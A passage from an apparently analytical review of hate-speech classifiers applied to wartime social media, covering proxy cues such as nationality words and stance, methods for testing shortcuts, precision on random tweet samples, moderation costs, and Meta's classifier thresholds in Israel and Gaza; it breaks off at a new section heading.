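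A classifier trained on the Ukrainian corpus could also treat Putin's name as a sign of hostility, since it is among the 25 most frequent words in offensive tweets but not in the other tweets. Nobody seems to have tested this. In Grimminger and Klinger's election tweets, "sleepy" is one of the ten words most typical of the hostile class, probably because "Sleepy Joe" was a search term. A classifier trained on those tweets might wrongly label a tweet about feeling sleepy as hostile.

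There is less evidence about military vocabulary. Wang and Culotta's classifier of toxic comments gave a large weight to "slaughter", among other words, which their annotators judged a spurious cue. A classifier with that association could flag a witness's account of a massacre. In the Ukrainian corpus, "rockets" is common in both classes and anti-aircraft defence appears only in the neutral list, so military words as a whole may not raise scores there.

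Profanity is a special case because whether it is a proxy cue depends on how the label is defined. A classifier that flags every swear word would be right under Zampieri's definition but often wrong under Stetsenko's merged labels. The phrase "go fuck yourself" is in Stetsenko's offensive list, but it also comes from border guards' reply to a Russian warship on the first day of the full-scale invasion. That reply became a Ukrainian national slogan, and someone might quote it to cheer up a friend without attacking anybody.

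Sigurbergsson and Derczynski found that profanity misled their classifiers even when the task was to decide whether a post that people had labelled offensive had a target. The models tended to mistake untargeted swearing for a targeted insult.

Classifiers can also use post length as a cue. Their English classifier tended to flag longer posts. The posts it wrongly flagged averaged 205 characters, compared with 108 for the offensive posts it missed. They suggest that a longer post has more room for a swear word. In Stetsenko's corpus, the offensive tweets are slightly shorter than the neutral ones, so a model trained there might learn to flag shorter tweets instead.

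### Dialect, stance and quoted abuse

Several studies that Jin and colleagues cite found that classifiers are much more likely to label a post offensive if its author writes in African American English. ToxDect-roberta's developers tried to correct this by having GPT-3 rewrite such tweets in standard English. If a classifier found the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This reduced the dialect bias more than their other methods did, but the resulting model had the worst group-name bias in Jin's comparison, so correcting one cue evidently does not correct the others.

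A similar problem could affect *surzhyk*, the mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that many Ukrainians speak, though this is only a guess. If soldiers and angry users write in surzhyk more often than official accounts do, a classifier might associate it with abuse.

Of the signs of hostility that classifiers might use in wartime posts, stance is the most important and one of the hardest to test. It seems at least as easy to learn as hostility. Grimminger and Klinger trained BERT to recognise both in the same 3,000 tweets. F1 was 0.64 for the 404 tweets against Biden, 0.53 for the 352 hostile tweets, and about 0.9 for the more numerous tweets in favour of a candidate. This does not prove that a classifier trained on Stetsenko's corpus uses stance as a sign of hostility.

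Pérez and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged people who were reporting abuse, for example by writing that others called them a bitch. Jin and colleagues found a related problem with harmless sentences that express a negative emotion, such as sadness or disapproval of racism. They used GPT-4o to identify the emotion in each test sentence and found 523 sentences of this kind. HateBERT, an older encoder, labelled only 32% of them correctly, compared with 91% of harmless sentences with a positive emotion. Perspective labelled 83% of the negative ones correctly, and Llama Guard 3 (8B) 94%.

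There was therefore a considerable risk that HateBERT would wrongly flag a Ukrainian's angry description of an attack, and the risk is much lower with a newer model. However, the test sentences were short and simple, and a tweet that quotes a Russian official's threat and only implicitly condemns it would be harder to classify.

### Political leanings inside the models

A model can also pick up associations before anyone fine-tunes it. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this by further pretraining four copies of RoBERTa, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, after filtering out text that was likely to be hateful. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same hate speech labels.

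The four classifiers were almost equally good overall, with F1 between 80.2 and 81.8 on one of the two datasets, but their scores differed slightly by target. The left-leaning copies scored higher on hate against Black people (89.8 and 89.9, against 88.0 and 88.8), and the right-leaning copies scored higher on hate against white people (86.4 and 86.9, against 85.1 and 86.2). This pattern did not hold for hate against men, for example, where the copy trained on right-leaning news did best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit forums did worst.

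These differences of one or two points could matter on a large platform, but the group-name effects in Jin's experiment were much bigger. Combining the partisan copies raised F1 to 83.6, above the best single copy. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the range of perspectives, but combining several models often helps whatever their political leanings.

Debevc and colleagues studied the question by prompting each model to answer as a libertarian or authoritarian of the left or right, or as a centrist. This moved some models' answers to a political questionnaire almost from one end of the scale to the other, but it had little effect on hate speech detection. The assigned politics and the wording of the persona each accounted for a standard deviation of at most about 0.13 in the probability of hate. A role assigned in a prompt differs from a leaning acquired in pretraining, so the experiment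 does not rule out the bias that Feng's team found.

A more direct risk is that a model reacts to the politics of the people in the post. In the Austrian manifesto experiment, Vallejo Vera and Driggers changed only the party named in a statement. The effects were much larger than in either of these studies, although the experiment measured attitudes to immigration rather than hostility.

### Testing for a shortcut

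The most convincing test of a group-name cue is to swap the name and leave the rest of the post alone. If s is the classifier's score, the effect of writing "Russians" in place of "Poles" is the average over many posts of

s(post with "Russians") − s(post with "Poles")

Since nothing else changes, a difference that persists over many posts must come from the name. Whether that difference is an error depends on the post. Changing "The Russians shelled the hospital" to "The Poles shelled the hospital" may turn a news report into a false accusation that could stir up hatred, and Stetsenko's fourth criterion might make it offensive. The test therefore needs sentences whose correct label stays the same when the name is swapped, such as "The Russians arrived late" or "Death to all Russians".

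Masking a word means deleting it or replacing it with a blank and checking how much the classifier's score changes. It can be used on words with no natural substitute, such as "rockets". If masking a nationality word barely changes the score, the classifier may still be using nationality, because "Moscow" or "the invaders" in the same tweet may supply the same information. Masking can also change the score just by making the sentence odd.

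Attribution methods divide a score among the words of a post. Pérez and colleagues used integrated gradients, which starts from a blank input and moves towards the real post in many small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each part of the input. For input number xᵢ, with starting value xᵢ′, the contribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

where a runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real post. Adding up a word's numbers gives its contribution, and the contributions of all the words add up to the difference between the two scores. This is a good way to find suspicious words in posts that the classifier got wrong. It can't tell whether the word deserved its influence, and results from two or three posts say little about how often the problem occurs.

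HateCheck, whose sentences Hofmann's team added to their German comments, is the best-known functional test suite, a set of sentences grouped by the ability they test. Its makers interviewed staff of non-governmental organisations and devised 29 tests, including ones for sentences that condemn hate. A classifier that fails on the sentences condemning hate has a clear weakness, but one that passes might still fail on real tweets, which are longer and messier. HateCheck also covers only the seven groups in Jin's experiment, so a team working on war-related posts would have to add nationalities, soldiers, leaders and quoted threats.

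The remaining method is to hold out one side or one event from training. A team could train on hostile posts by supporters of Ukraine and test on hostile posts by supporters of Russia, or train on tweets from September to December 2022 and test on tweets from the following months, when the campaign for Leopard tanks brought new vocabulary. A large fall in recall would show that the classifier had learned something specific to the training data, but would not identify what it had learned. When Grimminger and Klinger trained on Davidson's tweets and tested on their own, F1 for the hostile class was 0.14, compared with 0.53 when they trained on their own tweets. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 93% of the non-hostile tweets as hostile. Since more than four fifths of Davidson's tweets are hateful or offensive, the class ratio may explain this better than any particular word.

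Wang and Culotta's method tests the training data instead of the model. For each sentence s that contains a word w, their program finds the sentence s* with the most similar context but without w, then compares the labels people gave to the two:

τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

N is the number of sentences containing w, and y is 1 for toxic and −1 for non-toxic. A τ near 0 means that the label seldom changes when the word is replaced, so the word is probably a proxy cue. They combined this figure with others, including how close the matches were, to predict which words people would call spurious. The predictions scored 0.82 for toxic comments and 0.69 for toxic tweets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the mistakes involved words too rare to have good matches, which would be a serious problem with 500 offensive tweets.

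### What removing a cue costs

In the invented example, suppose the classifier relies only on the word "Russians" and a researcher deletes that word from the data. The classifier would miss 150 offensive tweets that it used to catch and stop flagging 77 neutral ones. It would label 73 fewer of the 2,043 tweets correctly, a drop in accuracy of 3.6 percentage points. But if only 5% of the tweets containing the word in ordinary traffic were offensive, deleting it would prevent about 19 false alarms for every offensive tweet missed. Deleting the word would then improve accuracy on ordinary traffic while lowering it on a test set from the original collection.

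When Wang and Culotta removed spurious words from their toxicity classifiers, accuracy on posts where those words had been misleading rose by up to 20 points for comments and 30 points for tweets. In the film and book reviews they also studied, performance fell by about 20 points where such words had been helpful. Performance across all the reviews gradually declined, because the words helped in more of the test reviews than they misled.

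Deleting words is harder to justify with an encoder, because the name may identify the target and the model can often predict a missing nationality from the rest of the post. Jin and colleagues instead subtracted the average effect of the group's name, measured in their template test, from each score. Perspective's recall rose from 0.62 to 0.78 for women and from 0.55 to 0.75 for disabled people, while precision fell by only two or three points. Its average F1 over the seven groups rose from 0.84 to 0.88. The adjustment had almost no effect on ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 1 and a small subtraction rarely moved one across the threshold.

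So a correction can reduce errors without lowering overall performance. But the program must know which group a post is about, and the correction would not help with cues that nobody has tested.

### Comparing two sides by toxicity score

Proxy cues are a particular problem when researchers use a classifier to find out which side in a conflict is more abusive. Bin Zia, Ul Haq and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine*, collected 25 million tweets from the days around the full-scale invasion. They chose 38 pro-Ukrainian hashtags and 11 pro-Russian ones, and scored the tweets with Perspective's severe toxicity measure. At a threshold of 0.5, 14.7% of the tweets with pro-Russian hashtags counted as toxic, compared with 5.9% of those with pro-Ukrainian hashtags.

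Some of that gap may come from how Bin Zia and colleagues assigned tweets to sides. They noticed that supporters of Ukraine often used pro-Russian hashtags to attack Putin, and tweets naming Putin were more toxic than those naming any other leader they compared. If opponents of Russia wrote a fifth of the tweets with pro-Russian hashtags, and half of the opponents' tweets were toxic, the toxicity rate among Russia's actual supporters would be about 5.9%, the same as on the other side. The true share of opponents is unknown.

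Classifier error could also produce the gap. If π is the share of tweets that are really toxic, r the recall and f the share of harmless tweets that the tool wrongly flags, the reported share is

q = πr + (1 − π)f

Suppose 5% of each side's tweets are toxic and Perspective catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless tweets on one side and about 11% on the other, it will label 5.9% of the first side's tweets as toxic and 14.7% of the second's. Error rates could differ that much if the sides write about different things. The toxic tweets with pro-Russian hashtags mostly contained swearing about Western hypocrisy over Palestine, Syria and Iraq. More of the pro-Russian tweets also came from South Asia and Africa, and nobody has shown that Perspective scores the English written there in the same way as American English.

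Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo (2025) avoided the hashtag problem in *'Congratulations, morons'* by grouping about 102,000 users according to whose tweets they shared. Their data on the war runs from January to December 2022. Of the five groups, the two that supported Russia again had the most toxic posts by Perspective's scores, but the differences were tiny. A post from the most toxic group scored higher than one from the second most toxic group 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. No other gap between neighbouring groups in the ranking was larger. With 75 million retweets, even differences that small were statistically significant.

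The two results are hard to reconcile. If scores on each side formed bell curves of equal width, Bin Zia's percentages would imply that a pro-Russian tweet scored as more toxic than a pro-Ukrainian one about 64% of the time. Toxicity scores don't form neat bell curves, and the studies covered different periods and users. Opponents' use of pro-Russian hashtags may also explain part of the discrepancy. A weakness of Axelrod's method is that the team selected users who repeatedly posted or shared terms such as "nazism" and "genocide", which might raise a toxicity score even in a discussion of history.

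Grimminger and Klinger's election study avoids classifier error because a person judged the stance and hostility of every tweet. Of the tweets in favour of Trump, 12.9% were hostile, compared with 11.4% of those in favour of Biden. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Insulting search terms are still a problem for the comparison, and one annotator did nearly all the labelling, so her politics could have affected the labels. A language model labelled Gerard and colleagues' far larger collection from the 2024 election, so anyone using those labels to compare parties would first need to know the model's error rates for each party.

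For the war in Ukraine, annotators could check the gap between 14.7% and 5.9% without a classifier. They would read 1,000 random tweets with each set of hashtags, judging toxicity with the hashtags hidden and the author's side with them visible. If the true rates were those that Perspective reported, the difference of 8.8 points would have a standard error of only 1.3 points. The annotators should include people who sympathise with each side. Comparing their labels with Perspective's scores would also give the tool's error rates for each set of hashtags, which researchers could use to correct the figures for the other million tweets.

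## Performance on ordinary social media traffic

A classifier can do well on a war corpus and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a platform, because precision falls as hostile posts become rarer. Let π be prevalence, r recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of neutral posts that the classifier wrongly flags. Out of all posts, a share πr are hostile and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f are neutral and flagged, so

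precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

In Stetsenko's final round, ELECTRA with the dense layer had a recall of 0.73 on offensive tweets and 0.90 on neutral ones, so its false positive rate, f, was 0.10. The table applies those rates to 100,000 posts.

| Hostile share of posts | Hostile posts flagged | Neutral posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 17,885 | 7,550 | 70% |
| 1% | 730 | 9,900 | 7% |
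| 0.29% | 212 | 9,971 | 2% |

The first row uses the class ratio of her corpus, and the last uses the average share of hateful tweets in the 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues. The last row slightly understates her model's precision, because her offensive label covers much more than hate speech. In the random Nigerian sample, 1.76% of tweets were hateful or offensive, and at that prevalence precision would be 12%.

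If 1% of posts are hostile, the model can wrongly flag no more than one in 136 neutral posts for at least half of its flagged posts to be hostile. Stetsenko's last test set had about 309 neutral tweets, which was too few to show that any model met this limit. Even a model that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of about one in 100.

The table's figures also depend on the assumption that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on ordinary posts. Checking this requires a labelled random sample, and few exist.

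### Results on random samples

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity, up to five popular open-source classifiers for each language or country, and two prompted language models with 8 billion parameters. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on older academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's short test sentences. Even the best model for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%.

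The 2026 audit used stricter labels and larger samples from the same day. Perspective had the highest average precision of the scoring models in all eight languages, so its results are the easiest to compare.

| Perspective's average precision | Academic datasets | HateDay | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40% | 38% | 31% |
| Spanish | 51% | 34% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| German | 54% | 19% | 12% |
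| English | 59% | 10% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 66% | 11% | 8% |
| Arabic | 19% | 10% | 8% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31% | 7% | 2% |

These drops could occur even if Perspective were just as good at telling ordinary tweets apart, because average precision depends on how common hateful posts are. Its chance level is the share of hateful posts, about 31% in English academic datasets and 0.4% in HateDay's English sample. Perspective scores 59% on the academic datasets, less than twice the chance level, and 10% on HateDay, about 25 times the chance level. Moderators work with ordinary traffic, however, where most of the English tweets that Perspective ranks highly are not hateful.

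Training on local posts can help a lot. In the Nigerian project, Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on 4,012 Nigerian tweets. The best had an average precision of about 34% on the random sample, compared with 4.3% for Perspective, 3.1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.6% for a model trained on American posts. The American-trained model gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you?" because it contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur. The best models scored much higher (83% to 90%) on the team's other test sets, which had many more hateful tweets. The random sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so the 34% is a rough figure.

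Some of the local model's advantage came from matching the definition behind the labels. Its average precision was 31% on HateDay's Nigerian tweets, which the team labelled partly by the definition used to train the model. In the audit, where labels were based on Twitter's policy, the best model tested on Nigerian tweets was Perspective, with only 5%, so the local model must have scored no higher. The share of hateful tweets was also lower in the audit, at 0.17% compared with 0.3%, but this difference seems too small to explain a sixfold drop in precision.

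The audit also tested OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1, prompted with a definition of hate speech. It found most of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms, because its definition included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group and listed age and serious disease as protected characteristics, neither of which was named in the annotators' definition. The team tried only one prompt and asked for a yes-or-no answer, so it could not raise a threshold to reduce false alarms. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and there seems to be no test of a newer model on a random sample.

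More recently, *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to check for genuine hate in the 2,000 most reposted English Bluesky posts from January to April 2026. GPT-4o was right on 97.7% of the 133 posts that people had also labelled. Only three of the 133 were hateful. GPT-4o found one of them and wrongly flagged one other post, so a program that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy. Three hateful posts are far too few to estimate recall, and heavily reposted posts are not typical of the platform.

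### Which posts the classifiers get wrong

Posts that are offensive but not hateful are the largest group of false alarms. They made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by score in the audit. In HateDay, offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, so even a classifier that seldom confuses the two will flag many offensive tweets. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, examined seven Twitter datasets and found that hateful tweets have few distinctive words, so wording does little to help a classifier tell the two apart.

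Fewer of these posts would be false alarms under a broad label like Stetsenko's, which covers insults aimed at one person, but swearing at nobody in particular would still cause some.

Quoted hate, as in the tweet asking who had called Ukrainians "subhumans", is a problem under either definition, and so is missing context. One high-scoring tweet in HateDay was a reply that read "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", and nobody can tell whether it is hateful without seeing the post it replied to. Stetsenko left replies out of her corpus, so a classifier trained on it would have no examples of them.

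Hateful tweets that the models missed were disproportionately about politics in 10 of HateDay's 12 samples. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, so the models had probably trained on few examples of it. Across the 12 samples, average precision was higher where the groups attacked in academic datasets more closely resembled those attacked in HateDay (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant relationship with the number of labelled posts available. Twelve samples can't establish a cause, and India had both the highest average precision and the most hate, which by itself raises average precision. Still, the result suggests that a team working on a war should label attacks on the groups being attacked in that war before trying to build a larger dataset.

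### Ranking posts for human reviewers

A classifier that is wrong about most of the posts it flags can still save reviewers a lot of work. In the audit, the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. Out of 100,000 tweets, about 290 would be hateful, and about 145 of those would be among the 3,200 with the highest scores. A reviewer reading those 3,200 would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

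Automatic removal at that cut-off would take down more than 3,000 tweets that broke no rule against hate. If a person reads each tweet before anything is removed, the same errors only add reading time. The classifier then only needs to rank a hateful tweet above most of the others, but with nearly 100,000 harmless tweets, a hateful tweet that scores higher than 97% of them still ranks below about 3,000.

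Finding the harder cases requires reading many more tweets. Reviewers of Nigerian Twitter could find 60% of the hate by reading the top 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, but would have to read the top 10% to find 76% of it. In most HateDay samples, finding more than 80% of the hate would require reading at least a tenth of all tweets, which for English is 5.1 million a day.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review for the audit. Their program combined each tweet's hate score with the likes, replies and reposts it received in its first ten minutes, so that reviewers would see popular hateful tweets first. Three simulated reviewers checked each tweet, each reading 100 an hour. The team used the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate. These moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets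 across the six languages with reported figures. Nearly all of the benefit was in English, French and German, and the effect in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese was close to zero.

The next table shows what more ambitious goals would require in all eight languages combined. It gives costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators | Annual cost |
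|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Preventing engagement is cheaper because two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while 11% got four fifths of the total. For English alone, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would cost 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% of revenue under Britain's Online Safety Act. The team concludes that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

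The simulation makes this look easier than it would be. It assumes that reviewers always judge correctly, although the audit's annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50). It counts wages but not management or office costs. It also treats the first ten minutes of engagement as preventable, although the program needed that engagement to rank the tweets. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if tweets that are popular early also get most of the later attention and reviewers reach them quickly.

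Researchers can also make a weak classifier more reliable by being strict about what they accept. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), an experiment in Nigeria, used the Nigerian classifier to find users who engaged in ethnic hate. It selected only people who had posted, shared or liked at least two posts that had a hate score above 0.9 and that a second model judged to be aimed at an ethnic group. When the researchers checked 50 of these users by hand, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate, though with so few users the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. This method misses many hateful users, which matters less in an experiment than in moderation.

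Perspective API, the best ranking tool in these studies, will end service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers who used it to measure toxicity will need another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat this problem as a lesson about relying on a company's tool for research. The open-source classifiers in HateDay would be poor replacements in some languages. The best one for Spanish had an average precision of 12%, about a third of Perspective's, although the best one for German slightly outperformed Perspective.

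### Moving to other datasets and later years

Some of the difficulty with ordinary traffic comes from training on one kind of conversation and then classifying another. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained BERT on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets from two other datasets. It found 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. Macro F1 was 0.90, which gave no hint of how badly it did on racism and sexism. (The 35% may say little about racism in general, since one user wrote nearly all the tweets in that class.)

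More than half of the Wikipedia comments were about topics such as editing and deleting articles. When the researchers removed the normal comments on these topics, the classifier improved by one to five percentage points on every class of tweet, including normal ones. It tended to label anything unfamiliar as toxic when they trained it only on comments about these topics.

A classifier trained on the Ukrainian war corpus could have the same problem, because all its neutral examples are about the war. A tweet about a football match resembles neither class, and nobody has tested how the model would classify one. The false-positive rate on ordinary Ukrainian tweets could therefore be well above or below the 10% in the first table.

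Classifiers can also get worse as language changes. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which performance fell sharply on posts written long before or after the training data. But such drops are easy to overestimate. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most did worse on the hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

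Most of that fall seems to come from a drop in the share of hateful posts. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores on the non-hateful class imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the data in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Based on those shares, GPT-4o's recall stayed at about 0.81, while its false-positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 would still have fallen to 0.63.

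The team's second experiment is better evidence that new vocabulary causes errors. It used 341 sentence pairs in which a newly coined word replaced an older one without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models labelled the two versions differently in more than 10% of pairs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective.

### Tweets about the invasion of Ukraine

New insults and targets appear in a war before anyone has time to label thousands of posts. In *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether updating a prompt could replace retraining. They labelled 4,000 English tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Ukraine set has 600 tweets, 237 of them hateful.

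Four commercial moderation tools found only 15% to 31% of the hateful tweets about the three events, and Perspective found the most. The paper does not give the thresholds, and lower thresholds would have caught more.

The researchers' own system, HateGuard, prompted GPT-4 with a series of questions about each tweet: whether it mentioned a group or person, whether it contained derogatory words, whether those words were directed at that target, and whether they incited hate. At the start of each quarter, a program extracted new targets and insults from 10 to 20 tweets and added them to the prompt. For comparison, the researchers retrained two older classifiers each quarter on labelled tweets from the previous quarter. The table gives precision, then recall, on the Ukraine tweets.

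| 2022 | HateGuard | BERT | Tweet-NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March (before retraining) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.24 |
| April to June | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| July to September | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.84 |
| October to December | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.81 |

HateGuard's advantage was greatest in the first months, when a platform would need it most. By the last quarter the retrained models had nearly caught up, although that quarter had only 60 tweets.

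The updated word lists may have contributed little to HateGuard's results. A single general prompt to GPT-4, with no updates, had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.79 on the Ukraine tweets. HateGuard therefore mainly reduced false alarms, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the new words from that of the step-by-step questions. Those questions also closely follow the guidelines the annotators used, which would make it easier for the model to match their labels. That is an advantage for a platform enforcing a written policy, but a team with a different definition can't assume it would get the same scores.

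HateGuard would still have trouble with ordinary traffic. Its overall precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.94 on the Ukraine tweets imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.2% of the non-hateful ones. If that rate held elsewhere, its precision would be 23% where 1% of tweets were hateful and 8% where 0.29% were. It had a precision of 0.97 on 1,500 more tweets in what the researchers call an "in-the-wild" test, but those tweets came from the same hashtag searches.

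### The missing wartime sample

HateDay and the 2026 audit both cover a single day on Twitter, 21 September 2022. Neither has a Ukrainian, Russian or Hebrew sample, and the Arabic tweets date from a year before the war in Gaza began. The Nigerian sample covers a longer period but only one country. These samples therefore provide no direct evidence of how any of the classifiers would perform on ordinary posts from a country at war. A newer random sample from a war zone does not seem to exist.

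A team could estimate a classifier's precision on ordinary traffic by running it on a random collection of Ukrainian posts and having annotators read 300 of those it flagged. If 7% of them were hostile, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out automatic removal. Estimating recall would take longer, because annotators would also have to look for hostile posts among those the classifier did not flag.

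## How platforms have run these classifiers during conflicts

Platforms hold the wartime posts that researchers lack, but they publish little about how their classifiers perform on those posts. The fullest record is of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine, because the company let a consultancy examine it. When Meta (2025) rejected accusations of bias in June 2025, it said that no other company had carried out and published such a review of the conflict.

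### Arabic and Hebrew moderation in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into wider violence, including Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Campaign groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and about a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent check for bias, and Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which interviewed staff and users and examined internal data.

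In its 2022 review, BSR found that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence. BSR found no sign that Meta meant to favour either side, but concluded that Meta's systems had treated Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

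The classifier was only part of the reason for the disproportionate effect on Palestinians. US law restricts support for designated terrorist organisations, and Meta's rules against praising them affect Palestinians more because Hamas governs Gaza. Some errors involved no classifier. A contractor copying terms from a US Treasury list blocked the hashtag AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to one of Islam's holiest mosques.

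Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and restricted their accounts, and it left up some praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis. Organisations that monitor antisemitism found posts that stayed online despite clearly breaking Meta's rules, but BSR could not verify their data. Meta couldn't say whether antisemitic posts had become more common, because it did not record which group a hateful post attacked.

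BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers were less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common than others, and the training labels came from human reviewers who did not always understand it. If a reviewer misreads a Palestinian idiom as a threat, the classifier learns the same mistake. Wrong removals could add strikes to an account and reduce how many people saw its later posts. Those strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed.

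None of this gives an error rate for either language. BSR notes that there was no "ground truth" for how much Meta should have removed, because nobody had measured how common rule-breaking posts were in Israel or the Palestinian territories. The per-user comparison adjusts for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for what they posted. If Arabic speakers wrote twice as many borderline posts, an equally accurate system would wrongly remove about twice as many of their posts. BSR considered the internal figures unfit for detailed disclosure and did not publish them, so outsiders can't judge how large the differences were. The missing Hebrew classifier is the firmest finding because it doesn't depend on those figures.

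### Lower thresholds after October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered how certain its classifiers had to be before it acted on a comment. The Wall Street Journal reported the change on 21 October, in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories*. According to the summary in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% in several countries in the region, then to 25% in Palestinian areas because violent content kept coming from there.

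The Oversight Board later confirmed that Meta had lowered its thresholds for hate speech and three other kinds of content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, but did not give the percentages.

The next table shows how such a change could affect 1,000 invented comments, 130 of them hostile. The scores are calibrated, so about 30% of the comments scoring around 0.30 are hostile.

| Score | Hostile comments | Harmless comments |
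|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 45 | 5 |
| 0.40 to 0.79 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.25 to 0.39 | 30 | 70 |
| Below 0.25 | 20 | 770 |

Each threshold then gives these results:

| Threshold | Comments removed | Hostile comments missed | Harmless comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 85 | 5 |
| 40% | 110 | 50 | 30 |
| 25% | 210 | 20 | 100 |

The first reduction catches 35 more hostile comments and removes 25 more harmless ones, while the second catches another 30 and removes another 70. If the classifier is less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, the second reduction removes even more harmless comments.

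A threshold also implies a view of how bad each mistake is. Let W be the harm of removing a harmless comment and M the harm of missing a hostile one. With accurate scores, the threshold that does the least harm is

t = W / (W + M)

A removal threshold of 80% implies that a wrong removal is four times as bad as a miss, while a threshold of 25% implies that it is only a third as bad.

Meta said it lowered the threshold because more comments from the Palestinian territories were breaking its rules. Such a rise could justify a lower threshold even if Meta weighed false positives against false negatives as before, because a classifier trained in calmer times will underestimate hostility when it becomes more common. But by the log-odds formula for a change in class ratio, the odds of hostility would need to have risen twelvefold, for example from 1% of comments to about 11%, for a comment scoring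 25% to be as likely to be hostile as one that used to score 80%. Meta does not seem to have published figures that would show whether this happened.

Some of Meta's staff objected to the Instagram change. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* drew on leaked documents about it, and Silicon UK's *Facebook ‘Restricted’ Palestinian News Content* quotes an engineer's concern that the change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against ...". Meta confirmed the change and called it a response to a "spike in hateful content". The company said it had since reversed the change but didn't give a date.

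Instagram also hid some comments that contained no hostile words. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes the emoji comment and two others that contained only hashtags, such as "freepalestine" and "ceasefirenow". Meta said it hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. A classifier that had learned to treat stance as a sign of hostility would make such mistakes, particularly at a low threshold, but the comments alone don't show why Instagram hid them.

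### The Al-Shifa and hostages cases

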